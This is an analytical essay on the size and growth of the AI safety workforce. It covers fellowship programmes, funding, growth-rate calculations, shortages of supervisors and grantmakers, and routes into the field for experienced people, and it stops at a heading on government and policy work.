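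People can also train in biosecurity and policy, but experiments on language models dominate, at least at MATS. Of its 126 offers in summer 2026, 107 went to people who had chosen the empirical track, although applicants could choose several tracks. Kidd compares MATS to an index fund that holds many different bets, including a few long shots. The comparison may fit the list of mentors, but most of the fellows are learning one broad kind of research.

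### Who pays

Charitable donors pay for most of the independent programmes. Zurek thinks that well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which won't fund whole categories of projects. Worldwide, between 30 and 60 grantmakers give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the whole field, not just training.

At summer 2026 rates, stipends and computing for 120 MATS fellows would cost about $3.2 million, before housing, food, travel and staff. If 90 of those fellows stayed on at the latest rate of $7,680 a month, their stipends alone would cost about $4.1 million for 6 months or $8.3 million for 12.

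Some money comes from smaller sources. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd for The Cognitive Revolution, has donated to MATS and recommended it to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor to AI safety. MATS in turn sponsors his podcast, a circular flow of money that he joked about on air.

Companies pay for their own programmes and lend mentors to the independent ones, and in return they get to know potential recruits. MATS advertises that fellows in Anthropic's stream frequently receive money and mentoring to finish their projects afterwards, and often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research. A four-month Anthropic fellowship costs about $127,000 per person in pay and computing, which is not much for a company that wants to see how someone works before hiring them.

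## The case for making the field many times larger

Several people who train newcomers think the field needs far more people. BlueDot's *Startup studio*, a plan for helping entrepreneurs start safety organisations, has the highest target, 100,000 full-time workers by 2030, up from about 2,000. BlueDot's recruitment page, *Work with us*, puts the need at "thousands more people". In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years.

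These numbers are weaker than the reasons for wanting growth. Neither BlueDot nor Kidd explains where the numbers come from, and both would benefit from a larger field because they run training programmes. Kidd points out his conflict of interest, describes the essay as "a lot of hot takes", and credits ChatGPT as co-author.

### Why field-builders want so many more people

AI companies are growing faster than the safety field, in both money and staff. Each new generation of models brings new abilities to test and new ways to fail, so if safety research grows more slowly than the industry, more problems go unexamined. Kidd estimates that the leading companies double or triple in size each year, while the number of researchers going into safety work grows by only 25%. If companies doubled each year, the number of safety researchers per company employee would fall by more than a third each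 year, and by three quarters over three years.

Kidd gives no source for the companies' growth rate, and the figure is probably too high as an estimate of staff growth. OpenAI's staff grew by about 78% a year between 2021 and 2025. The need for safety research also doesn't rise in step with headcount, since hiring more salespeople doesn't create more models to test. But a safety field growing by 20–30% a year would still quickly fall behind companies growing at OpenAI's rate.

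80,000 Hours adds that talent is "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few people achieve far more than the typical worker. Safety organisations can't offer such people the millions of dollars that AI companies can, so they need recruiters who can persuade candidates that the work matters. Because nobody can reliably spot the best people in advance, bringing in more people is one way to find them.

In a simple model, the chance that someone is at least x times as productive as the least productive worker is 1/x². The best person in a field of 10,000 would then be, on average, about 3.2 times as productive as the best in a field of 1,000. If very productive people were more common, with the chance close to 1/x, the ratio would approach ten.

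The model assumes that the extra 9,000 people are as promising as the first 1,000. They may not be, if the existing programmes already attract most of the best candidates. If a few people do most of the good, that could even justify a small field, because recruiters might achieve more by spending a year persuading ten of them than by training a thousand others. 80,000 Hours' answer is to look for candidates in new places. The Tarbell Fellowship, for instance, trains journalists to cover AI and supports them in professional newsrooms, so its fellows don't compete with programmers for the same jobs.

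The most distinctive argument is that recruiting multiplies effort, because an hour spent helping a capable person into the field may add years of research. Using its 10% assumption, 80,000 Hours credited BlueDot, which had seven staff, with nearly 100 careers. If BlueDot had employed seven people since it began in 2021, it would have used about 35 years of staff time, which is nearly three careers per year of staff time.

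If the courses made people only 1% more likely to join, BlueDot would be responsible for about ten careers, and each would have to last three and a half years for the staff to match what they could have done by working in the field directly. Many careers last longer than that, so the argument can hold even if its main assumption is very wrong. But the calculation leaves out the time of outside discussion leaders, and it treats an average recruit as equal to an average BlueDot employee. BlueDot has since grown to 20 staff and plans to reach 50 within a year. The new staff will probably have a harder job than the first seven, who could start with people already looking for a course.

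A commenter on Kidd's essay thinks that multiplier effects are "difficult to get and easy to overestimate". The commenter says newcomers are hard to keep on the right problem because they drift towards easier ones whose solutions won't help, and that MATS has drifted with them. If the commenter is right, the multiplier could be close to zero however many people the programmes train. Kidd disagrees and lists several lines of research that he thinks could make good use of many more people, including AI control, interpretability and governance.

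Recruiting also can't multiply effort indefinitely, since somebody eventually has to do the research. But the field seems far from having too many recruiters. When IAPS advertised a job helping to run its heavily oversubscribed policy fellowship, only a few qualified people applied.

### A fixed share of the industry

The simplest way to estimate how many people the field needs is to decide how large it should be compared with the rest of AI. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. If publications are a fair guide to spending, safety's share of spending would have to grow 11- to 33-fold to reach a third.

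Bengio and colleagues argue that bigger models won't solve the problems automatically. Understanding a model's inner workings, or testing whether it would use a dangerous ability, takes dedicated research, and because so few people have tried, more research may well make progress. This is a good reason to spend more, but not to spend a third in particular. They describe a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, so they seem to have chosen it because they think safety deserves equal weight, not because they estimated how much work there is to do. The money would also pay for more than AI safety in the usual sense, since one of their research areas is reducing bias.

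Turning the share into a number of people is even harder, because the result depends on which group the share is taken from. A third of the 11,000 employees in Olson's count of four AI companies would be about 3,700 people, so the field would need to be two or three times its present size. CSET estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States develop AI systems. A third of them would be 173,000, so the field would need to be about a hundred times its present size.

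The companies are probably the better starting point, because most of CSET's developers are unlikely to ever work on a frontier model. But a figure of a third of company staff would leave out the civil servants and independent testers who check the companies' work.

An earlier and much gloomier ratio had the same weakness. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, compared a guess of at least 100,000 people in machine learning with 300 safety researchers, a ratio of about 300 to one. The essay also compared OpenAI's roughly 400 employees with the approximately seven people on its "scalable alignment" team, a ratio of 57 to one.

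A research budget pays for computing power as well as researchers, and the two don't have to grow together. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives 5% of its computing power to safety research, 50% to capability research and 45% to customers. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. A company could keep such a promise with a small team running very large experiments. It could also hire a thousand safety researchers and give them too little computing power to do anything useful.

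### Comparisons with past projects

People also look at how many workers earlier projects needed. In the discussion under *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, one participant put the Human Genome Project at about 3,000 researchers, the particle physics laboratory CERN at about 3,000 people on site, and the ITER fusion experiment at about 2,000 engineers and scientists. The participant concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The participant got these figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough orders of magnitude at best.

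Better figures wouldn't settle the question because, as the same participant admitted, it is hard to choose a comparison. The participant put the Apollo programme at about 400,000 people, more than a hundred times as many as the genome project. Some of the difference arises because the Apollo total includes people who built the hardware, while the genome figure covers only researchers. A count for AI safety would also be much higher if it included every engineer who installs a safety measure that others designed.

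Another difference is that nobody knows how to divide up the problem of aligning a system smarter than its makers the way biologists divided up the genome. Once biologists had a method for reading short stretches of DNA, they could split the genome among laboratories, and more laboratories meant faster progress.

These comparisons also suggest a target of a few thousand people, which is much lower than BlueDot's and perhaps two or three times the size of the present field. Someone who wants 100,000 could reply that AI safety is a collection of problems, from interpretability to international agreements, and that each might need a few thousand people, but they would then have to list the problems.

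### Counting unfilled jobs

Vacancies are useful evidence of need because somebody has already decided to pay for the work. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers AI safety and security jobs posted on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026, an average of about 1,200 a year. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, a 2026 newsletter by Conor, put the number of jobs then open at more than 300. Filling all 300 at once would enlarge a field of 1,300 to 1,900 FTEs by 16–23%, roughly a year's growth at the current rate.

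The number of vacancies depends heavily on which employers and roles are counted. 80,000 Hours' job board has listed 28 safety, policy and security roles each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, though security staff may not belong in a count of safety researchers. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) leaves the big AI companies out of its main figures and found 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on one day in June. Trends are also hard to interpret. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, by 80,000 Hours, warns that the organisation has become better at finding jobs over the years, so a rise in postings may partly reflect that improvement.

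The number of vacancies can also overstate how much a field needs to grow. A researcher who moves from one safety organisation to another fills one vacancy and creates a new one. Some jobs stay open because the employer is very selective, and more applicants of the usual kind wouldn't fill them.

A bigger problem is that vacancies reflect what organisations can afford today. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* warns that advertised openings don't measure the field's true need, and many senior jobs are never advertised. If nobody has founded an organisation to work on a problem, there are no vacancies for it, however serious the problem is.

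The field could grow fast if more money arrived. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Very few people are available to choose the projects. If a worker costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $20 billion would pay for 10,000 people for eight years. Some of the money would go into investments instead of salaries, but paying for a field of 10,000 now seems possible.

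### Listing the tasks

The case would be more convincing if it listed the work that needs doing and estimated the staff for each task. BlueDot has come closest, with a plan to stockpile protective masks for a pandemic, which could be started with a bioweapon developed with AI's help. Workers who supply food, water and power will stay home if they fear infection, and a lockdown will then collapse. BlueDot wants reusable masks for these workers, and it divides the job into designing masks that fit different faces, manufacturing them cheaply, and distributing them quickly.

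BlueDot knew of fewer than ten people working on this full time, though it estimated that stockpiles for North America would cost $1 billion to $20 billion. It didn't estimate how many people the project needs. Reaching 100,000 people this way would take something like a thousand problems with a hundred people working on each.

The method works best where people already know what to do. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his team's main difficulty used to be finding the ideal approach, and is now getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation. A manager could list those measures and make a reasonable guess at how many engineers each one needs.

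Nobody can calculate how many people it will take to solve a problem with no known solution. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* explains that a practical solution has to leave AI systems useful enough to compete with less safe ones and keep working as the systems improve, and that finding one may be very hard. Ten people might be enough, or even 10,000 might fail. Funders face the same uncertainty when they choose what to support. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* was written by a grantmaker who has no spreadsheet showing how much risk each grant removes, and who wouldn't trust one.

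A list of tasks would at least show where people are missing. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post, argues that very few people in AI safety work directly on aligning superintelligent systems, and that most do things that might help indirectly. It takes no position on whether this is a mistake. If it is, making the field ten times larger with the same mix of jobs would be an expensive way to correct it. Moving a few dozen people from other safety work to direct work on alignment might achieve as much, and sooner.

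### How long growth would take

If the field grew 25% a year from McAleese's figure of 1,100 FTEs in 2025, it would take 9.9 years to reach 10,000 people, a round number chosen for illustration. The calculation is log(10,000/1,100) ÷ log(1.25).

The starting number also matters. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan of BlueDot said that two to three thousand people were working full time on making AI go well, so the table also uses 2,500 as a starting number. The last column uses BlueDot's earlier figure of 2,000 and its target of 100,000.

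| Growth per year | 1,100 to 10,000 | 2,500 to 10,000 | 2,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.9 years | 6.2 years | 17.5 years |
| 50% | 5.4 years | 3.4 years | 9.6 years |
| 100% | 3.2 years | 2.0 years | 5.6 years |

If the field grew 25% a year, close to the technical field's recent rate, its 1,100 people would become 10,000 in the middle of 2035. Kidd's tenfold increase in eight years would require growth of 33% a year, which looks achievable, but a hundredfold increase over the same period would require 78%. BlueDot's 100,000 by 2030 looks out of reach, because the field would have to more than double every year until then.

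Fast growth also means that many people in the field are beginners. If the field doubles every year and nobody leaves, half its people always have less than a year's experience. At 50% growth the share is a third, and at 25% it is a fifth. Doubling every year from 1,100 people would require 4,400 new workers in the third year. That is more than twice the number of research fellows expected in 2026, and all of the new workers would need supervisors.

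Even a field that doubles every year will reach 10,000 people too late if very powerful AI arrives as soon as some people expect. Geoffrey Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect AI research to be fully automated within a year or two.

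Faster growth would still help, but it would increase the work done by less than it increases the headcount. Starting from 1,100 people, three years of 25% annual growth would give about 2,150, and three years of doubling would give 8,800, about four times as many. But the field would do only about 2.4 times as much work over those three years (11,100 person-years against 4,700), because most of the extra people would arrive near the end. People who are still learning would also do much of that work.

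Someone with a three-year forecast should therefore prioritise people who can be useful within months, by persuading experienced engineers and researchers to switch fields and expanding short courses for people who already have most of the skills. A new doctoral programme would produce its first graduates after the three years are up. With a ten-year forecast, doctoral programmes and student groups look much better, and steady growth of 25% might be enough.

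Slowing AI development would also help by giving recruits more time to become useful. Irving thinks governments should start slowing the race to superintelligence now. He doesn't think it is too late to hire, and Resolution, where he works, is looking for people to help align superintelligence. Shah expects the first automated AI researchers to be expensive and inefficient, which would put years between their arrival and an explosion in AI progress. That would give people who start training in 2027 time to contribute.

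Another reason to start early comes from Gan's model, in which safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage of AI development, so knowledge gained early protects against more of the total risk. Gan is writing about computing power, but the same reasoning applies to people, as long as what they learn about today's models still holds for later ones.

### Could a few people be enough?

Some hard problems needed very few people. The participant who compared AI safety with Apollo also gave the opposite example, Newton, who worked out the law of universal gravitation alone. If aligning advanced AI depends mostly on one or two deep ideas, a field of 10,000 might produce thousands of competent papers without finding them. Good researchers also tend to pursue their own directions, so four times as many of them won't necessarily finish in a quarter of the time. Some ideas take years to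 develop regardless of how many researchers there are.

Newton is a less helpful example of a lone genius than he seems. He relied on decades of other people's measurements of the planets, and nobody could have picked him out in advance as the one person worth funding. Lone thinkers who succeeded are also better remembered than the many who got nowhere. And while Newton's theory of gravity didn't depend on anyone adopting it, somebody would have to test a brilliant idea about alignment on real models, persuade companies to use it, and check that they had.

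Another participant agreed that a few thousand people might be enough but argued that having too few would be much worse than having too many. Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about AI risk, that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early. Suppose the field grows to 10,000 people when 3,000 would have been enough. At $250,000 each, employing the extra 7,000 people would waste $1.75 billion a year, and society would lose the other work they might have done. That is a lot of money, but it is little to pay for insurance against a catastrophe, provided the extra people make one less likely.

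This reply is a good reason to aim above one's best guess, but it doesn't help make that guess. The same reasoning would support 100,000 people or a million until somebody estimates how much each additional group would achieve. The reply also assumes that surplus workers do no harm. Kidd thinks funders could cut grants if the field grew too large. If he is right, the field could correct an excess of people faster than a shortage, because it takes much longer to train an experienced researcher than to cancel a grant.

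## The case that experienced people, not newcomers, are scarce

Many AI safety employers already get more applications than they can read properly, but they are short of people who can work with little help and people who can supervise others. If so, recruiting thousands more beginners would mostly lengthen the queue for a small number of supervisors. The main evidence comes from two sets of interviews by MATS, which trains beginners and has some interest in finding that employers rely on fellowships.

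### What employers told MATS

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams (a forum pseudonym), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The interviews were anonymous, took place in early 2024 and lasted between 30 minutes and two hours each. The interviewers wrote up what they took to be the shared view without counting answers, so readers can't tell how many interviewees held any particular opinion.

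The team sorted researchers into three types. Suppose a group wants to know whether a model behaves worse when nobody is monitoring it. A Connector starts the line of research by working out why a model might do this and what sort of experiment would reveal it. An Iterator runs the experiments quickly, using each result to choose the next. An Amplifier supports the others by managing people, keeping the project on schedule and explaining the results to outsiders. The types are loose, and experienced researchers often fit more than one.

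In 2024 nearly everyone wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the big AI companies hoped experienced Iterators would clear their backlog of experiments. Small organisations wanted Iterators too, because most had formed around one Connector's idea and had little use for a second Connector. Organisations approaching 20 staff began to need Amplifiers more. Hardly anyone wanted inexperienced Connectors, although many applicants to MATS hoped to become Connectors. One interviewee, asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, said that plenty of them were around and that their ideas often weren't very good.

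The second study is based on 23 interviews in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman of MATS Research did all the interviews and analysis, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, so it may have missed employers it didn't know. Few of the interviews were about governance.

By then, demand for Amplifiers was growing. Technical employers still wanted Iterators most, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the experiments. Employers had also become choosier. In 2024 the MATS team thought that even inexperienced Iterators could contribute a lot to a group with many experiments to run, but the employers Teichman spoke to mostly wanted people who could set their own research agenda and be useful immediately.

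When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. He thought the three types still made sense and that companies now wanted something closer to a mixture of Connector and Iterator. The people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need later, which is a reason to trust employers' complaints about the present more than their forecasts.

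### Too few supervisors

Suppose an organisation has two senior researchers and enough money for eight juniors. Each senior can supervise perhaps two people before the quality of the help drops, so the money for the other four juniors goes unspent. A bad hire would take up one of only four places, so the organisation chooses people who need hardly any help, and they usually have years of experience. An applicant with one finished project doesn't get the job, and so doesn't get the experience that would have made them worth hiring. A few years later, the field has one fewer person who could supervise others.

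Employers try to reduce the risk by hiring people they know. Teichman found that having worked with a candidate, or trusting someone who had, mattered more than credentials, interviews or publications. References from ordinary academics count for little because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. Employers value fellowships partly because they work as long job interviews, but three months is often too short to tell a researcher who can work alone from one who does well only under close supervision.

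A rough calculation suggests that research fellows could far outnumber the junior posts open to them. Suppose the field has 1,500 people, a third of them senior, and each senior person supervises two juniors. That makes 1,000 junior posts. If each junior stays for three years, about 330 posts open up each year, and 25% annual growth adds 250 more. There would be fewer than 600 openings a year, while about 2,000 people pass through research fellowships in 2026.

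The number of people looking for jobs is probably lower than this, because some fellows do several fellowships and others are students who aren't yet looking. MATS, the best-known programme, also reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety.

Not all employers fit the pattern. Some of the larger organisations in Teichman's study had enough supervisors but couldn't get internal approval for more posts. The leading AI companies mostly use their existing engineers, who know the companies' systems and have years of software experience, to build safety measures into products. More mentors for outside fellows would therefore do little to fill those jobs.

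### How fast supervisors can multiply

In a simple model of what limits the number of supervisors, each senior supervises k juniors, a junior takes T years to mature, and a junior stays in the field and becomes a senior with probability r. If k is 2, T is 3 and r is 0.6, then 100 seniors have 200 juniors. About 67 finish their training each year and 40 of those stay, so the number of seniors grows by 40% a year if no seniors leave. In general, the growth rate is kr/T minus the share of seniors who leave each year. If 10% leave, growth falls to 30%. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI safety, and the values here are illustrative.

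The formula assumes that a third of the juniors are always about to finish. In a growing field, more of them are beginners, so the formula somewhat overestimates growth. A more cautious version assumes that juniors are trained in batches. In three years, 100 seniors turn 200 juniors into 120 new seniors, for a total of 220. That is growth of 30% a year, or (1 + kr)^(1/T) − 1.

| Assumptions | Growth if juniors are spread evenly | Growth in batches |
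|---|---|---|
| k = 2, T = 3, r = 0.6 | 40% | 30% |
| More juniors each (k = 3) | 60% | 41% |
| More juniors stay (r = 0.9) | 60% | 41% |
| Faster training (T = 2) | 60% | 48% |
| Half the seniors don't supervise (k = 1) | 20% | 17% |
| Overloaded seniors (k = 3, T = 4, r = 0.5) | 38% | 26% |

In the simple formula, raising k or r by half has the same effect as cutting T by a third. In the batch version, cutting T matters most, because new seniors start supervising sooner. T also has the most room to improve, because skilled engineers from other fields arrive with much of the training already done. The share who stay can't exceed 100%, and supervisors' hours are limited. The 2024 study suggests such an engineer may need six months or more to become a useful Iterator. If these engineers could supervise others after one year, the number of seniors would more than double each year. Few would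 be ready that soon, but even a handful would help.

The last row shows why employers hesitate to give each supervisor more people. If juniors who get less attention take longer to learn and more of them give up, the field ends up with fewer seniors than if it had trained fewer juniors and given each more attention. Getting more seniors to supervise looks safer. k is an average over every senior in the field, including those who would rather do their own research, so if half of all seniors refuse to supervise, growth falls by almost half.

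Under the starting assumptions, the number of seniors would grow about as fast as the number of technical staff has recently (20–30% a year), so the shortage would persist without getting much worse. Seniors who arrive from outside the field would reduce the shortage directly, because nobody in it has to spend three years training them.

### Managers, operations staff and security specialists

Research managers like those at MATS can give juniors much of the help they need. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of publications by employers and trainers, lists research managers among the hardest people to find. Zurek had been in the field for only four months when she published it, but she got comments from several people with more experience and interviewed five senior operations professionals.

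She found a similar problem with heads of operations and chiefs of staff. Without one, an organisation may be unable to run a recruitment round or manage a larger team, so a single vacancy can delay hiring for several research posts. Organisations can usually hire people for finance and legal work from outside AI safety, but running a fellowship or managing its participants takes more knowledge of the field. Employers often have to choose between committed junior candidates and experienced ones who care less about the mission.

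The two MATS studies and Zurek's review differ somewhat on why experienced people are scarce. yams and colleagues found that Amplifiers were in good supply in the wider workforce, and that organisations often successfully hired ones who knew little about AI safety. But they also found that too few were entering the field to meet demand. This suggests that many people have the skills, but employers either aren't reaching them or are asking for more background than the job requires.

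Security specialists protect a company's models and systems from theft and attack. Nearly half the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills, according to Zurek, and very few programmes train people for this work. The figure doesn't show how many of those jobs go unfilled. Security is changing fast as models get better at hacking, and Zurek doesn't know whether this will increase the need for human specialists.

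The evidence on founders is weaker still. Zurek guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, and that only a handful have much effect. She found no solid evidence of too few founders, and no incubator has published figures on whether it struggles to find them. There are some reasons to suspect a shortage, though. Running an organisation is risky and often brings no more money or status than research does. Incubators also look for credibility, which people usually earn through research programmes, so someone who would make a good director but a mediocre researcher may never earn it. A shortage of leaders can be hard to see from outside, because the vacancy disappears when a researcher reluctantly takes over as director.

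### Grantmakers and the money from Anthropic

Grantmakers investigate projects and recommend which ones a donor should fund. Julian Hazell, formerly of Coefficient Giving, estimated in spring 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world did this for AI safety. Including programme leaders and advisers would bring his estimate to between 70 and 90. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 summary of the main funders, lists about 109 staff, including 70 at Coefficient and 13 at Longview Philanthropy. That total probably includes people who support grantmaking without investigating grants themselves, and many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses. The number of grantmakers may also have risen between the two counts.

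A good grantmaker does more than accept or reject applications. The policy fellowship at IAPS exists partly because Hazell suggested it and recommended funding it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In another case, Coefficient funded a new organisation started by two researchers who were leaving a major AI company. Both had other offers, and Catherine Brewer of Coefficient thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if her team had been slower or had fewer staff.

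The bulletin's figures add up to roughly $550 million of grants in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, although some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The 2026 total would be about $16 million per staff member. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, expected to give $250 million to AI safety with two people working on it.

Anthropic's stock-market listing could add much more. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company started trading on 19 November 2026 and that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell only 10% on the first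 day.

By early December, the listing had probably added little to the grantmakers' workload. The shortage predates the listing and comes mainly from existing funders raising their budgets. Those funders have also been hiring. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled over the same period. In those two teams, at least, staff numbers have grown nearly as fast as the field's money.

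The shortage of staff at funders may get worse in 2027. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would add about $1.85 billion a year, roughly doubling the 2026 total for AI safety. If each staff member handled $16 million a year, funders would need about 110 more staff, as many as they have now.

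The 5% figure is an assumption. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep its safety research inside the company and use its new public benefit fund, which will hold 5% of its shares, for other kinds of giving. Employees may be more interested in giving to safety. Much of the new money will probably still pass through organizations that are already short of staff, since Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main channels.

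Most of the evidence for a shortage comes from funders who are hiring. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. 80,000 Hours discloses that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written to recruit for Coefficient, told potential applicants that they would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. A Coefficient job page gives an average of over $10 million per grantmaker, which fits the bulletin's figures better.

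### Could funders just give the money away?

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a lack of grantmakers leaves millions of dollars unspent. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations, including METR, Apollo and MATS, that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on people, sometimes including Alexander, for a month or two to recommend millions of dollars in grants. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop doing it if it doesn't.

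Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations, but gave general reasons why a good one might be short of money. It may not want to depend too much on Coefficient, or it may be able to use more money, but less effectively than Coefficient's other options would. Coefficient also can't re-examine every recipient every few months. Most of the new staff's time, at least on his own team, would go into strategy and into finding founders for organisations that don't yet exist, which takes much longer than reading applications.

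Another commenter compared about 1,400 people in the field with 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker has only about three organisations to look after. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the number of people already in the field matters less than the number who could work in it with funding.

Finding a founder and helping to build an organisation can take months, so the ratio of 28 to one doesn't show that grantmakers have time to spare. But if Coefficient could give another $10 million to MATS tomorrow and chooses not to, the value of one more grantmaker is only the difference between what that person would fund and what MATS would have done with the money. That difference may still be large, but it is smaller than the recruitment notice implies.

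Alexander also complained that organisations beg for applicants, receive thousands and then reject all of them. He had heard from Hazell that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. Hazell and Muehlhauser replied that this isn't required, and that Coefficient Giving has hired people straight from university who directed large sums in grants within 18 months. In spring 2026, Coefficient was looking for ten or more grantmakers and senior generalists, and extended the deadline because too few people had applied. Muehlhauser added that his organisation can take on only so many early-career staff before it needs more experienced managers.

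### Experienced people who can't get in

Experienced people may have trouble joining the field even if they are scarce. Two people trying to move into AI safety, one from business operations and one from technology consulting, looked into this in 2026. They approached about 20 organisations, mostly about operations and management roles, and conducted seven interviews and received one written answer. They found that the most reliable way in was a personal connection. One small research organisation had just filled its operations post through a referral and didn't see hiring as one of its main problems, so the shortage may be more serious for employers without good contacts.

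Several interviewees thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop. A former organiser of an AI safety group doubted this. He thought people new to the field would need a lot of individual mentoring to understand its competing views, and that those who didn't understand them would be hard to promote later. If he is right, experienced recruits also take supervisors' time, though perhaps less than beginners do.

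The same pair then did 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced people changing careers and seven with employers and people who match candidates to jobs. The career changers had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as law, government, healthcare and technology. One went through eight stages of selection over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 could no longer justify the effort, and five had started building something of their own.

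Employers saw the same process differently. One received 670 applications for a single post. Another routinely found at least 20 people in a hiring round who seemed ready to start. A third found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials.

These interviews can't show how common either experience is. The interviewers had a personal stake in the answer, and most of the career changers came forward after reading the interviewers' first article, about how hard it is to get into the field. Somebody who found a job within a month had less reason to reply. But the interviews are evidence against the idea that experienced people don't exist. Either these candidates lack something the work requires, or employers struggle to recognise what they have. A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience recalls several people in AI safety dismissing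 former government employees as too rigid, although public health workers often have to act on new problems with little information.

### Is the field looking in the wrong places?

Zurek wrote that there were almost no experienced field-builders to recruit outside AI safety, except perhaps people who had organised effective altruism groups. This astonished commenters. One pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation more than a century old with chapters in every state. Trade unions, churches, health campaigns and voter registration drives also employ people who are good at recruiting volunteers and turning some into leaders. The commenter suggested that if the field is happy with the people it already has, it should admit this and stop claiming that nobody else exists.

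Zurek replied that she meant there were no obvious groups to recruit from, since people with this experience rarely have "field-builder" in their job title. A recruiter could still look for union organisers or heads of volunteering. They would probably have most of the skills to run a network of student groups, which mostly involves finding and supporting good organisers. They would be less suited to choosing research projects for a fellowship until they had learned more about AI safety.

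The interviews with employers can't establish whether this is a true shortage, because none of the studies measured how long senior posts stay open, how many qualified people apply, or whether employers tried offering more money. Hiring managers in almost any industry prefer experienced staff to beginners, since training is expensive and a trained employee may leave. The MATS interviews mostly show that employers in AI safety have the same preference. Zurek's review adds little independent support because, as she warns, it relies heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient.

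Data on pay would be especially useful. In most industries, an employer who can't fill an important post raises the salary or relaxes the requirements. A charity may not be able to match what AI companies pay, but if it leaves a post open for a year without doing either, it may not need the person as badly as it thinks.

### Ways in for people in mid-career

Most fellowships suit people who can spare three months with no guarantee of a job afterwards. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 forum post, suggests a different route. Organisers would pick people with an outstanding record in another profession and invite them to a short workshop without requiring an application. Those who wanted to switch would receive a grant to cover the transition and then be matched with a co-founder or a team of advisers.

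The organisers of an event called Praxis have already tried something like the first step on a small scale. They looked through the results of debating competitions, invited some of the most successful debaters of the past decade, and gave them reading and two days of talks on AI safety. The organisers are now helping those who were interested to apply for jobs and programmes. The post gives no figures on how many have found work.

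A sceptical commenter thought the difficulty of getting into AI safety might be useful because it selects for committed people, though it also excludes people with families to support. The commenter was especially wary of debaters, who might "very persuasively convince us to pursue the wrong strategy". The post claims that a week of reading and a weekend workshop would be enough preparation. That looks optimistic, at least for jobs that involve choosing research or grants, but it is more plausible for an accountant or an events manager.

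A commenter on Muehlhauser's post proposed starting grantmakers part-time, with very small budgets. Funders would look at how the projects turned out and give the best grantmakers more money and eventually a full-time job. Funders would learn something about a person's judgement before trusting them with millions, but this would take a while because it often takes a year or more to tell whether a project was worth funding.

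Some employers in Teichman's study wanted longer trials, so that they could see whether a candidate works independently. Others wanted four-week trials used only to assess people for jobs, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce much less research. Employers also asked for standard mentor evaluations of qualities such as judgement, speed and independence, so that a stranger could compare fellows from different groups. A four-week trial would suit many experienced candidates better than a three-month fellowship, but four weeks is still more leave than most jobs allow.

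## People for government and policy work

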